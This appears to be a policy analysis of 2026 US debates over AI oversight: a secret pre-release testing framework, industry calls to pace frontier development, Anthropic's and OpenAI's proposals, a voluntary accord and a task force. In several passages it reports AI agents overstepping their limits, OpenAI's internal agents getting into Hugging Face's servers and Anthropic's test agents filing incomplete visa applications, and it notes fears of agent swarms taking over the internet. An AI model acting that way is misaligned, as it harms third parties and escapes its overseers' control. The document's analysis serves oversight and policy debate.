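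Rapid development can also be an argument for binding rules. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that the time between model generations was "measured in weeks", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. He called a later voluntary accord "no substitute for hard law". If he is right about the pace, a company that skips one 30-day review may have a new model ready soon after officials notice.

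The first known use of the framework was encouraging but showed little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore learned of the Astra review from OpenAI itself. The Congressional Research Service identified a bigger weakness in the framework, that a major developer can decline to take part.

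Open-weight models are another gap. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the framework covers proprietary models. If so, it leaves out the models for which review before release matters most. At Black Hat, Cairncross called open-source AI "vital" to spreading American technology abroad and said the administration wanted to promote it.

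On 19 November, the White House announced that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that he had clashed with other officials and with the industry over how to increase oversight without burdensome rules.

### The secret text

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Campus Technology, citing Politico, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to continue A/B testing, which compares two versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House reportedly agreed. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according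 to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A small company preparing a powerful model therefore knew less about the rules than its biggest competitors.

The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies for failing to provide it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that the first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long, with nearly all of the pages blanked out. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

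That refusal came on 30 October. The government had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Its list of them at least gives an idea of what exists, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order of 24 May is the only record that the government cites on its legal authority.
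- The other 28 records are emails to AI labs, and one letter from Commerce, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, so officials were already clearing customers for early access five weeks before the framework was finished. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June.

The government's reasons for secrecy seem to have changed. In September a White House spokesperson said officials did not have to "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In October the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. Yet the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process.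 As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A published benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to do well on it. The case seems weaker for keeping secret the rules about who can take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can dispute a result. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public also has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

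Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials now control the release of new models and decide which customers can use them, with no outside oversight. The claim about releases goes further than the evidence, since the framework is formally voluntary and nobody has shown that officials used it to block a release. The claim about customers has more support, because the withheld emails concern the customers whom officials had cleared. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and leads to mistakes that more openness could prevent.

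### What waiting costs

If governments set up a framework before any pause or slowdown, developers will keep improving frontier models while officials prepare. The first limit will therefore apply to more capable models than the ones that caused the alarm.

The length of task that AI can complete gives a rough idea of how much AI could advance between 2 June 2026, when Trump signed the order, and early February 2027, when his later AI task force is due to report. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 244/*d* over the period, which is about 244 days.

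Estimates of the doubling time, *d*, vary. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months, or about 122 days. The third doubling time in the table, 207 days, is close to the roughly seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025. The last column is calculated from a hypothetical model that can complete an eight-hour task on 2 June.

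| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 60 days | Growth in 244 days | An eight-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 1.6-fold | 6.7-fold | 54 hours |
| 122 days | Anthropic, about four months | 1.4-fold | 4-fold | 32 hours |
| 207 days | Close to METR's trend for 2019 to 2025 | 1.2-fold | 2.3-fold | 18 hours |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and all three results in the last column are above that. A correction it made in March also cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day rate may be too fast. A model that can complete a task four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous, because it might be no better at breaking into a bank, or it might have just become able to do so.

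The 244 days also overstate how long the August framework took, since the agencies finished it in 60. Task length would have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 in that time. Supporters of "framework first" can reasonably take this as evidence that governments can prepare quickly. But even 60 days was long enough for a serious incident, since OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers on day 39. Finishing the framework sooner would probably not have helped, because the order ties government access to a planned release, and OpenAI had built the model mainly responsible for the incident to use in its own research.

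The same arithmetic also counts against some restrictions. At a doubling time of 122 days, the frontier advances by about 19% during a 30-day review and by about 67% during a 90-day one. A company that must hold back its model for 90 days could fall far behind a rival that does not, which gives some support to Trump's objection in May. Restrictions that need a new law also suffer from delay, because development continues while Congress debates them.

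How much the delay matters depends on what the government could have done instead. Officials could act almost at once against a single model, as the June withdrawal showed, but they had no comparable tool for slowing the whole field. Waiting for a framework therefore did not hold up a slowdown that was ready to start. Supporters of "framework first" also need a way to tell when the wait is over. A seven-page voluntary text might satisfy some of them, but others would want independent testers and a duty to report incidents. While the White House keeps the text secret, neither group can check whether it meets their conditions.

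## The industry call to build the means of slowing AI before using them

In July 2026, while the White House was finishing its testing framework, employees of the companies that build frontier models called for a way to slow the whole field. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July, 1,134 of them asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development, or recursive self-improvement, means using AI systems to build better ones. The signers feared that it could speed up until people no longer understood or controlled the results.

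### What the staff asked for

Many of the signers were senior. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Google's head of AI safety, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, along with two of his co-founders. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger Simon Willison reported that it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including that of Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

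According to Fortune (2026), the signers complained that the world has no tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", but they did not ask any company to slow down. A company could endorse the letter and immediately start its largest training run without contradicting it. Some supporters clearly did want a slowdown, including Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Others could sign while hoping that nobody would ever need the tools. The signers also did not claim that a slowdown must wait until the tools exist, so the letter does not argue for "framework first".

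The tools would also have to do more than the White House framework, whose reviewers examine one model at a time, mainly for hacking ability. To slow a whole field, officials would need to know how fast it is moving and whether each developer is keeping to the agreed pace. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. If he is right, even companies that sincerely agreed to slow down could not tell whether they had.

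### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

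He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He argues that spending an extra year or two studying current models could now greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to keep training models rather than pause, but to take long enough to make each one safe and have outsiders confirm that they have done so.

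His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as the company's own risk team. They would report incidents, check how the company trains its models, and test the finished ones. Companies can do this voluntarily, so governments would have to act only to compel those that refuse. Anthropic committed to it at once, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Slowing development doesn't depend on this step, and the step wouldn't itself slow a company down, since evaluators can monitor development at any speed.

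Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A slowdown would need such measurements. However, the blogger thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

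The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator invited in by Anthropic cannot fine the company, though it can embarrass it.

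The next step is what Amodei calls democratic coordination, in which frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, this could take the form of a checkpoint. A model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance further or go on sale until its developer had produced evidence of particular safety properties.

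Much of the delay Amodei wants depends on government. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so he wants officials to help arrange talks between them and grant limited exemptions. He also considers regulation "the most effective method of pacing", because it covers companies that will not cooperate. But laws take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel.

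The antitrust obstacle may be easier to remove than it sounds. Lawfare has proposed that Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information. Even without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research by its effects and not treat it as automatically illegal. Such guidance would protect companies less in a joint pause than in joint research, though, and Lawfare regards a coordinated pause as the hardest case for antitrust law.

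Governments would have to carry out the last part of the plan, global coordination. Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese developers are free to continue, so the longest delays would have to wait for an agreement with China. He thinks shorter delays are possible before then, because the United States could give up some of its lead.

Amodei's position is closest to "both at once", since he wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. In June he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a single law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could develop AI. He still called stopping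 or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The plan asks Congress to build up CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before giving it much more to do. CAISI would get a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once it had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release.

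Even then, CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Amodei's proposal eight days later differed most sharply on this point, since he wanted the government to be able to block a release.

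The blueprint therefore puts the institution before the mandatory test, but it does not propose a restriction to follow them. OpenAI does not claim that a slowdown must wait for CAISI, or that a stronger CAISI would make one unnecessary. It says that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any single company, and that elected governments need better information to make them. Supporters of any of the four positions on what should come first could accept most of this.

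The plan would have covered the July attack only in part. OpenAI wants companies to report serious incidents involving deployed models, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal research. OpenAI also wants approved outside assessors to check periodically on powerful models in internal use and on progress towards recursive self-improvement. A check at the right time could have covered the model.

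A bigger problem is that Congress could weaken the plan by not funding it. If CAISI stayed as small as it is now, it might never have enough capacity for the mandatory evaluations to begin. If funding ran short after they began, CAISI would miss its deadlines and companies could release their models anyway. OpenAI has a fair reason for the deadline, because an understaffed office could otherwise delay every release indefinitely, but its rule leaves the public to bear all the consequences of a weak regulator.

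The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the risks that a federal framework covers, once that framework is in place, so that companies have one set of rules. Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. States could add to a weak federal framework under his plan but not under OpenAI's.

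### The case for building the tools early

The best argument for preparing first comes from competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the industry increasingly expects to need a slowdown, but no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but the worst outcome for each is to slow down while the other races. If neither can see what the other is training, both will race.

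Verification could change this, because each company could then make its restraint depend on the other's. Anthropic has made such a promise, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. That condition can't be met without a way to verify what the others are doing.

Early preparation could also make a later restriction better in three ways:

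- **Faster.** Officials would already have legal authority, tests and people who knew how to run them. In June they shut off Anthropic's models quickly but needed weeks to settle the terms for restoring access.
- **Narrower.** With a checkpoint, officials could stop only the model that had failed it. Without one, they would probably have to use a crude threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and stop every developer above it.
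- **Easier to check.** An evaluator inside a company could see from its systems whether staff were using a banned model for research. An outsider would have to take the company's word.

These advantages are greatest for limits on training and internal use, and much smaller for limits on release, because the public can check those. The readiness argument therefore supports building verification before a general slowdown, but does little to justify putting off every limit until then.

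### Promises without a date

Critics doubted that the companies meant to use the tools. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote about the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers set no deadline for building the tools, named no event that would trigger their use, and identified no model that a company would hold back. A company could honestly support preparation for years without ever slowing down, because it could always wait for a better test or more reliable verification.

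Sinofsky's version of the objection is too simple. If Anthropic alone had stopped in July, its rivals would have carried on, and the signers said openly that no company or country would slow down unilaterally. But the objection applies well to the conditions that companies put on their promises. OpenAI's mandatory evaluations would begin when CAISI was ready, but OpenAI gave no date. Anthropic's competitors controlled the trigger for its promise to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, recalls describing Anthropic's promise as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

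Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection by giving specific lengths of time. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delays are meant to give people time to study a new model before companies use it to build the next one.

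Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic would go through six more generations of models between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days per generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

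Even the longer total probably overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, which would slow their work but not stop it. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable. Still, a legally required wait would have a clear trigger, and Congress could mandate it before anyone had worked out how to measure the frontier. An inspector would only need to know when a company finished training a model and what its staff used the model for afterwards.

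### The companies' own pauses

Both companies have stopped some work without any law requiring them to. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in the spring. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding the model back.

Anthropic went further in the autumn, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January. Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

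The delay seems to have been useful. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total gives little indication of how serious the issues were. But the work required no new agency, treaty or way of measuring the frontier, and it made the company's model weights harder to steal. A company can therefore achieve some of a framework's aims while it waits for one.

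It is much harder to confirm that Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see it start. The best evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, believes there was some delay. The delay affected a future product more than the ones Anthropic was selling, since the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

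Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that delays repeatedly will fall behind unless its rivals do the same. Once it falls behind, its restraint will matter less because another company will be building the most capable models.

There is little sign that they have. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It must have trained them earlier, so the releases do not show how fast it was training in November, but they do show that it was still releasing new models, whereas Anthropic soon began holding them back. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, but that clearly did not commit the company, since on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that its rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled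 with doom".

Executives who agree with Amodei may not want the same thing. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied to the September essay with "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not affect recursive self-improvement, which happens inside companies before any release. Altman endorsed pacing and embedded evaluators, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man accepted the full plan.

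The voluntary pauses are good evidence that a company can stop some of its own work before a state framework exists, but weak evidence that an industry can. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and none could hold a competitor to the same terms. A law could do that, and some companies want one. The American Conservative raises a serious objection, arguing that coordinated pacing would create a cartel because established companies could afford the rules and new ones could not. A short wait that applied only to the few companies training the most capable models would be less open to this objection than a licence required of everyone. The danger of a cartel is greater if those companies write the rules themselves, as they would under the voluntary standards that Amodei wants in the meantime.

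## The Trump administration's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. By 20 September President Trump and Vice President JD Vance had rejected new government rules. Over the following weeks the administration offered a temporary task force and a voluntary accord with six companies, and argued that it already had the legal powers it needed. Nobody in the administration appears to have said outright that a pause or slowdown should wait until a national-security framework exists. Most officials either treated a framework as a substitute for a slowdown or opposed any new limits.

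### What the officials said

Trump was the most dismissive. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, quotes posts in which he claimed that the only "guardrail" AI needed was a strong president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". This was opposition to any new limit, since he offered no system of testing or reporting in its place. He moved closer to "framework instead" in October, when he set up a task force whose head has to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the name for AI that Trump ordered the executive branch to use from 29 September.)

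Vance sounded more worried. On the All-In Podcast, a business and technology show, he asked why the people at the frontier were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said. He added that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences against it (NDTV).

Vance was addressing the companies, although out of context this sounds like a call for restriction first. He wanted them to stop voluntarily or else distribute defensive tools, and in the same interview he told them not to ask the government for regulation. He therefore opposed a government limit, and he did not offer a government framework either, because he left defense to the companies. Galbraith argues that Vance and Trump hold the same position in substance, and on this question that seems right.

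Vance's advice to stop amounts to a unilateral pause, during which rivals would carry on. He had a better point about the tools, saying that companies desperate to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models were "being denied access". But his own administration was partly responsible. The Commerce Department cut off access to two of those models in June, and officials were still clearing trusted partners for early access to new models when the White House finished its testing framework.

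Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came closest to proposing a framework instead of a slowdown. In an interview on 17 October, he said that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", and that a developer was responsible if its product hacked someone's website. He was considering a legal duty to report incidents. But he wanted the government to stay informed at each step while "not holding people back from making these developments" (MeriTalk (2026)). Under this kind of oversight, companies would still choose how fast to develop AI.

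Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted a framework partly to keep Congress from acting. He told a conference in California on 4 November that the aim was to make Americans confident that the companies would "do the right thing". Otherwise, he said, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He too treats the framework as a substitute for restrictions, mainly new legislation. But he seems willing to restrict individual companies, if not the whole field. Some weeks earlier, he had said that the government could use export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate (Infobae, *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios*, 2026).

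David Sacks was already close to the "framework instead" position in May, when he argued for hardening the government's systems. He has since taken on a study of AI risk for the task force. The position of Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is less clear. The White House lists his office's releases and speeches up to 29 October, and their titles concern science funding, medals and technology agreements with countries such as Finland. None of the titles mentions a pause or a slowdown, although he may have mentioned the subject in a speech about something else.

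Among administration officials, Secretary of State Marco Rubio came closest to a "framework first" position. At a press conference in Athens, a reporter asked him about the government's responsibility to prevent AI companies from developing systems that could threaten humanity. Rubio replied that the government "has set up a process" to examine possible regulation and safeguards, according to Prokerala's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026). His answer leaves open the possibility of a later limit, but he did not say that a limit had to wait for the process to finish, or that one would follow.

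### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord. Amodei signed for Anthropic, company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). Microsoft, whose chief executive had endorsed Amodei's call, and Amazon, whose warning led to the June withdrawal, did not sign.

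The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December they met members of the task force and set dates for these measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
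| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three and receive their reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no official can use it to fine a company or hold back a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce it indirectly, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertised audits it had not carried out. This would not apply to a company that openly abandoned the Accord, because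 it would not have deceived anyone.

The Accord would be a weak framework even if every company kept its promises. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to pass the findings to the government. Amodei's embedded evaluators, by contrast, would have reported incidents. Duball reads the Accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The four layers also don't affect the pace of development, so a company could comply fully while training new models faster than before.

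The agreement still has some value. Its promise about hacking is broad enough to cover unreleased models, like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face. The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump signed the agreement five weeks before Michael warned about the 535 legislators.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. He said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and protect the interests of all Americans (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks and former secretary of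 state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government, according to Hindustan Times. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Michael has other interests in the outcome. He is helping to oversee an industry on which his own department increasingly depends. He says about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million staff use AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier. The Pentagon is also in court with Anthropic over the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Michael told The Information that he expected the government to win and that, on the task force, he would treat Anthropic like any other AI company.

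The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts its 120 days from that meeting, which would make its report due on 12 February 2027, rather than 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The list does not include a pause or slowdown, though a standard that models had to meet before release could work as a restriction.

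Three committees do much of the work. Michael's covers reporting and response, Kupor's critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's law enforcement and responsibility (CNA). Clayton was to run a separate working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the outgoing national cyber director. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", presumably the study Sacks is leading. These subjects go well beyond hacking, the focus of the August testing framework.

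The charter's most significant idea is a possible legal duty to report incidents. The task force is to consider whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Meanwhile, Michael's committee is designing the channels for these warnings.

A case involving Anthropic shows why officials want this. Between May and August, AI agents the company was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems and to keep it from happening again. In mid-October the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day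 clock*). But officials will find it hard to prove that a notification was late if they have not told companies what to report or how soon.

A reporting duty would not restrict development, so supporters of all four positions on the order could accept it. It would matter most to those who want a framework first, because reports would give officials evidence for a later limit. It would also be the first part of the administration's framework that is mandatory for companies.

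Little of what the task force has done binds anyone. The White House said the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Stan. The December meeting produced the dates for the Accord, and officials there repeated their view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography were not "an immediate and widespread threat". The companies' minimum standards are due on 31 January, within two weeks of the task force's report whichever way its deadline is counted, so the task force's members will have to decide whether voluntary controls are enough before they can see how the controls work.

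### The argument that existing law is enough

Trump says he already has "tremendous" power, and Michael considers current laws "more than sufficient." These are the administration's main reasons for not asking Congress for more authority. Clayton likewise expects the FTC or the Justice Department to deal with any wrongdoing.

The administration is right that AI companies do not operate outside the law. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still illegal, and people can sue a developer whose negligence has harmed them. The Justice Department has created its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases, under a memorandum dated 13 October that it made public on 5 November. In June, officials also got two models shut off in a few hours.

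The July attack is a harder test because American hacking law mainly covers people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor cannot charge the agents. A civil court might well accept Clayton's principle that developers are responsible for what their products do, which would help settle who pays, but a lawsuit comes after the harm.

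The Justice Department's plans have a similar gap. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memorandum focuses on the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. In the Hugging Face and visa cases, the models did something unexpected while their developers were testing them, and no outsider was misusing them.

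The administration's agenda also counts against the argument that existing law is more than sufficient. The task force is to consider whether to make incident reporting compulsory, which would hardly be necessary if the argument were right. Existing law may also not give the government the power to restrict development, since Bullock and colleagues thought a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new statute.

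Michael cites the June withdrawal as his example of what the government can already do. He says Anthropic came under export controls two hours after it refused to take down a model, though the refusal is in dispute. Even by his account, the controls governed who could use a finished model, not the training of a new one.

Michael based his conclusion on his own reading of the law and on what Ferguson had told him. In his November speech he promised that the task force would publish "in the next week or two", meaning by 18 November, a list of the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies. As of early December there was no sign of the list, so the public has only the two officials' assurance. With the list, outsiders could see which laws apply to unreleased models and which allow officials to act before anyone gets hurt.

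The claim also creates a problem for anyone who wants a framework first. If the government already has ample power over AI companies, it could impose some limits now without waiting for new institutions. The administration would then have the means to slow development and be choosing not to use them.

### The argument from regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it, often to keep out competitors. Vance told the broadcaster Steve Deace in September that the solution was to hold technology companies accountable, "not to give them regulatory protection and allow regulatory capture" (Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026)). But he had accepted on the All-In Podcast that Amodei was sincere and that capture was not his motive.

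The two remarks are consistent, because a sincere proposal can still protect the company that makes it. A slowdown that held every developer in place would benefit whoever was ahead, and Anthropic says it was several months ahead in the spring. Large companies can also spread the cost of audits and lawyers over far more revenue than a start-up can. Zuckerberg's complaint about his rivals' talk of doom fits this theory, since his company has been trying to catch up, but it fits equally well with the leading developers being the first to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

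The details of a proposal are better evidence than its author's motives. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws, which would save it money and trouble, so some suspicion of that proposal is reasonable. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to the companies with the most advanced models, including his own, but not to small developers. Anthropic also voluntarily gave up some of its lead, which makes it less likely that the company is seeking protection from competitors.

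The danger of regulatory capture seems greater with the approach the administration chose instead. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to write new safety standards and best practices, so six of the industry's most powerful companies will write standards that smaller rivals may later have to meet. Three of them had already commented on a draft of the August testing framework. Congress could also pass a law that favours the largest companies, but their competitors could at least read the bill and lobby against it.

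The risk of regulatory capture is an objection to badly designed rules. It applies to a testing regime as much as to a pause, so it is no reason to adopt one before the other. Vance's alternative, accountability, also requires some rules, because a court or regulator has to know what a company should have done.

### The Democrats' reply

Two House Democrats criticised the task force soon after Trump announced it. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise.

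Trahan's objection is the more serious. A national-security framework has to last, and Trump set up this group for 120 days. He can ignore its report, and a successor could reverse whatever he adopts. Clayton has cited the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI, but both bodies have statutory powers to inspect and punish companies. A task force can recommend a similar regulator, but only Congress can give it comparable powers.

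Gottheimer now has a partial answer. The December dates are specific enough for the public to notice if a company has not hired an auditor by the new year. It will be much harder for outsiders to tell whether the auditor finds any problems and whether the company then fixes them.

In these remarks, neither of them asked for a pause. Trahan wanted the government's strategy to have the authority of Congress. Lawmakers could provide that through a law that only requires model testing and reporting, or through one that also stops development.

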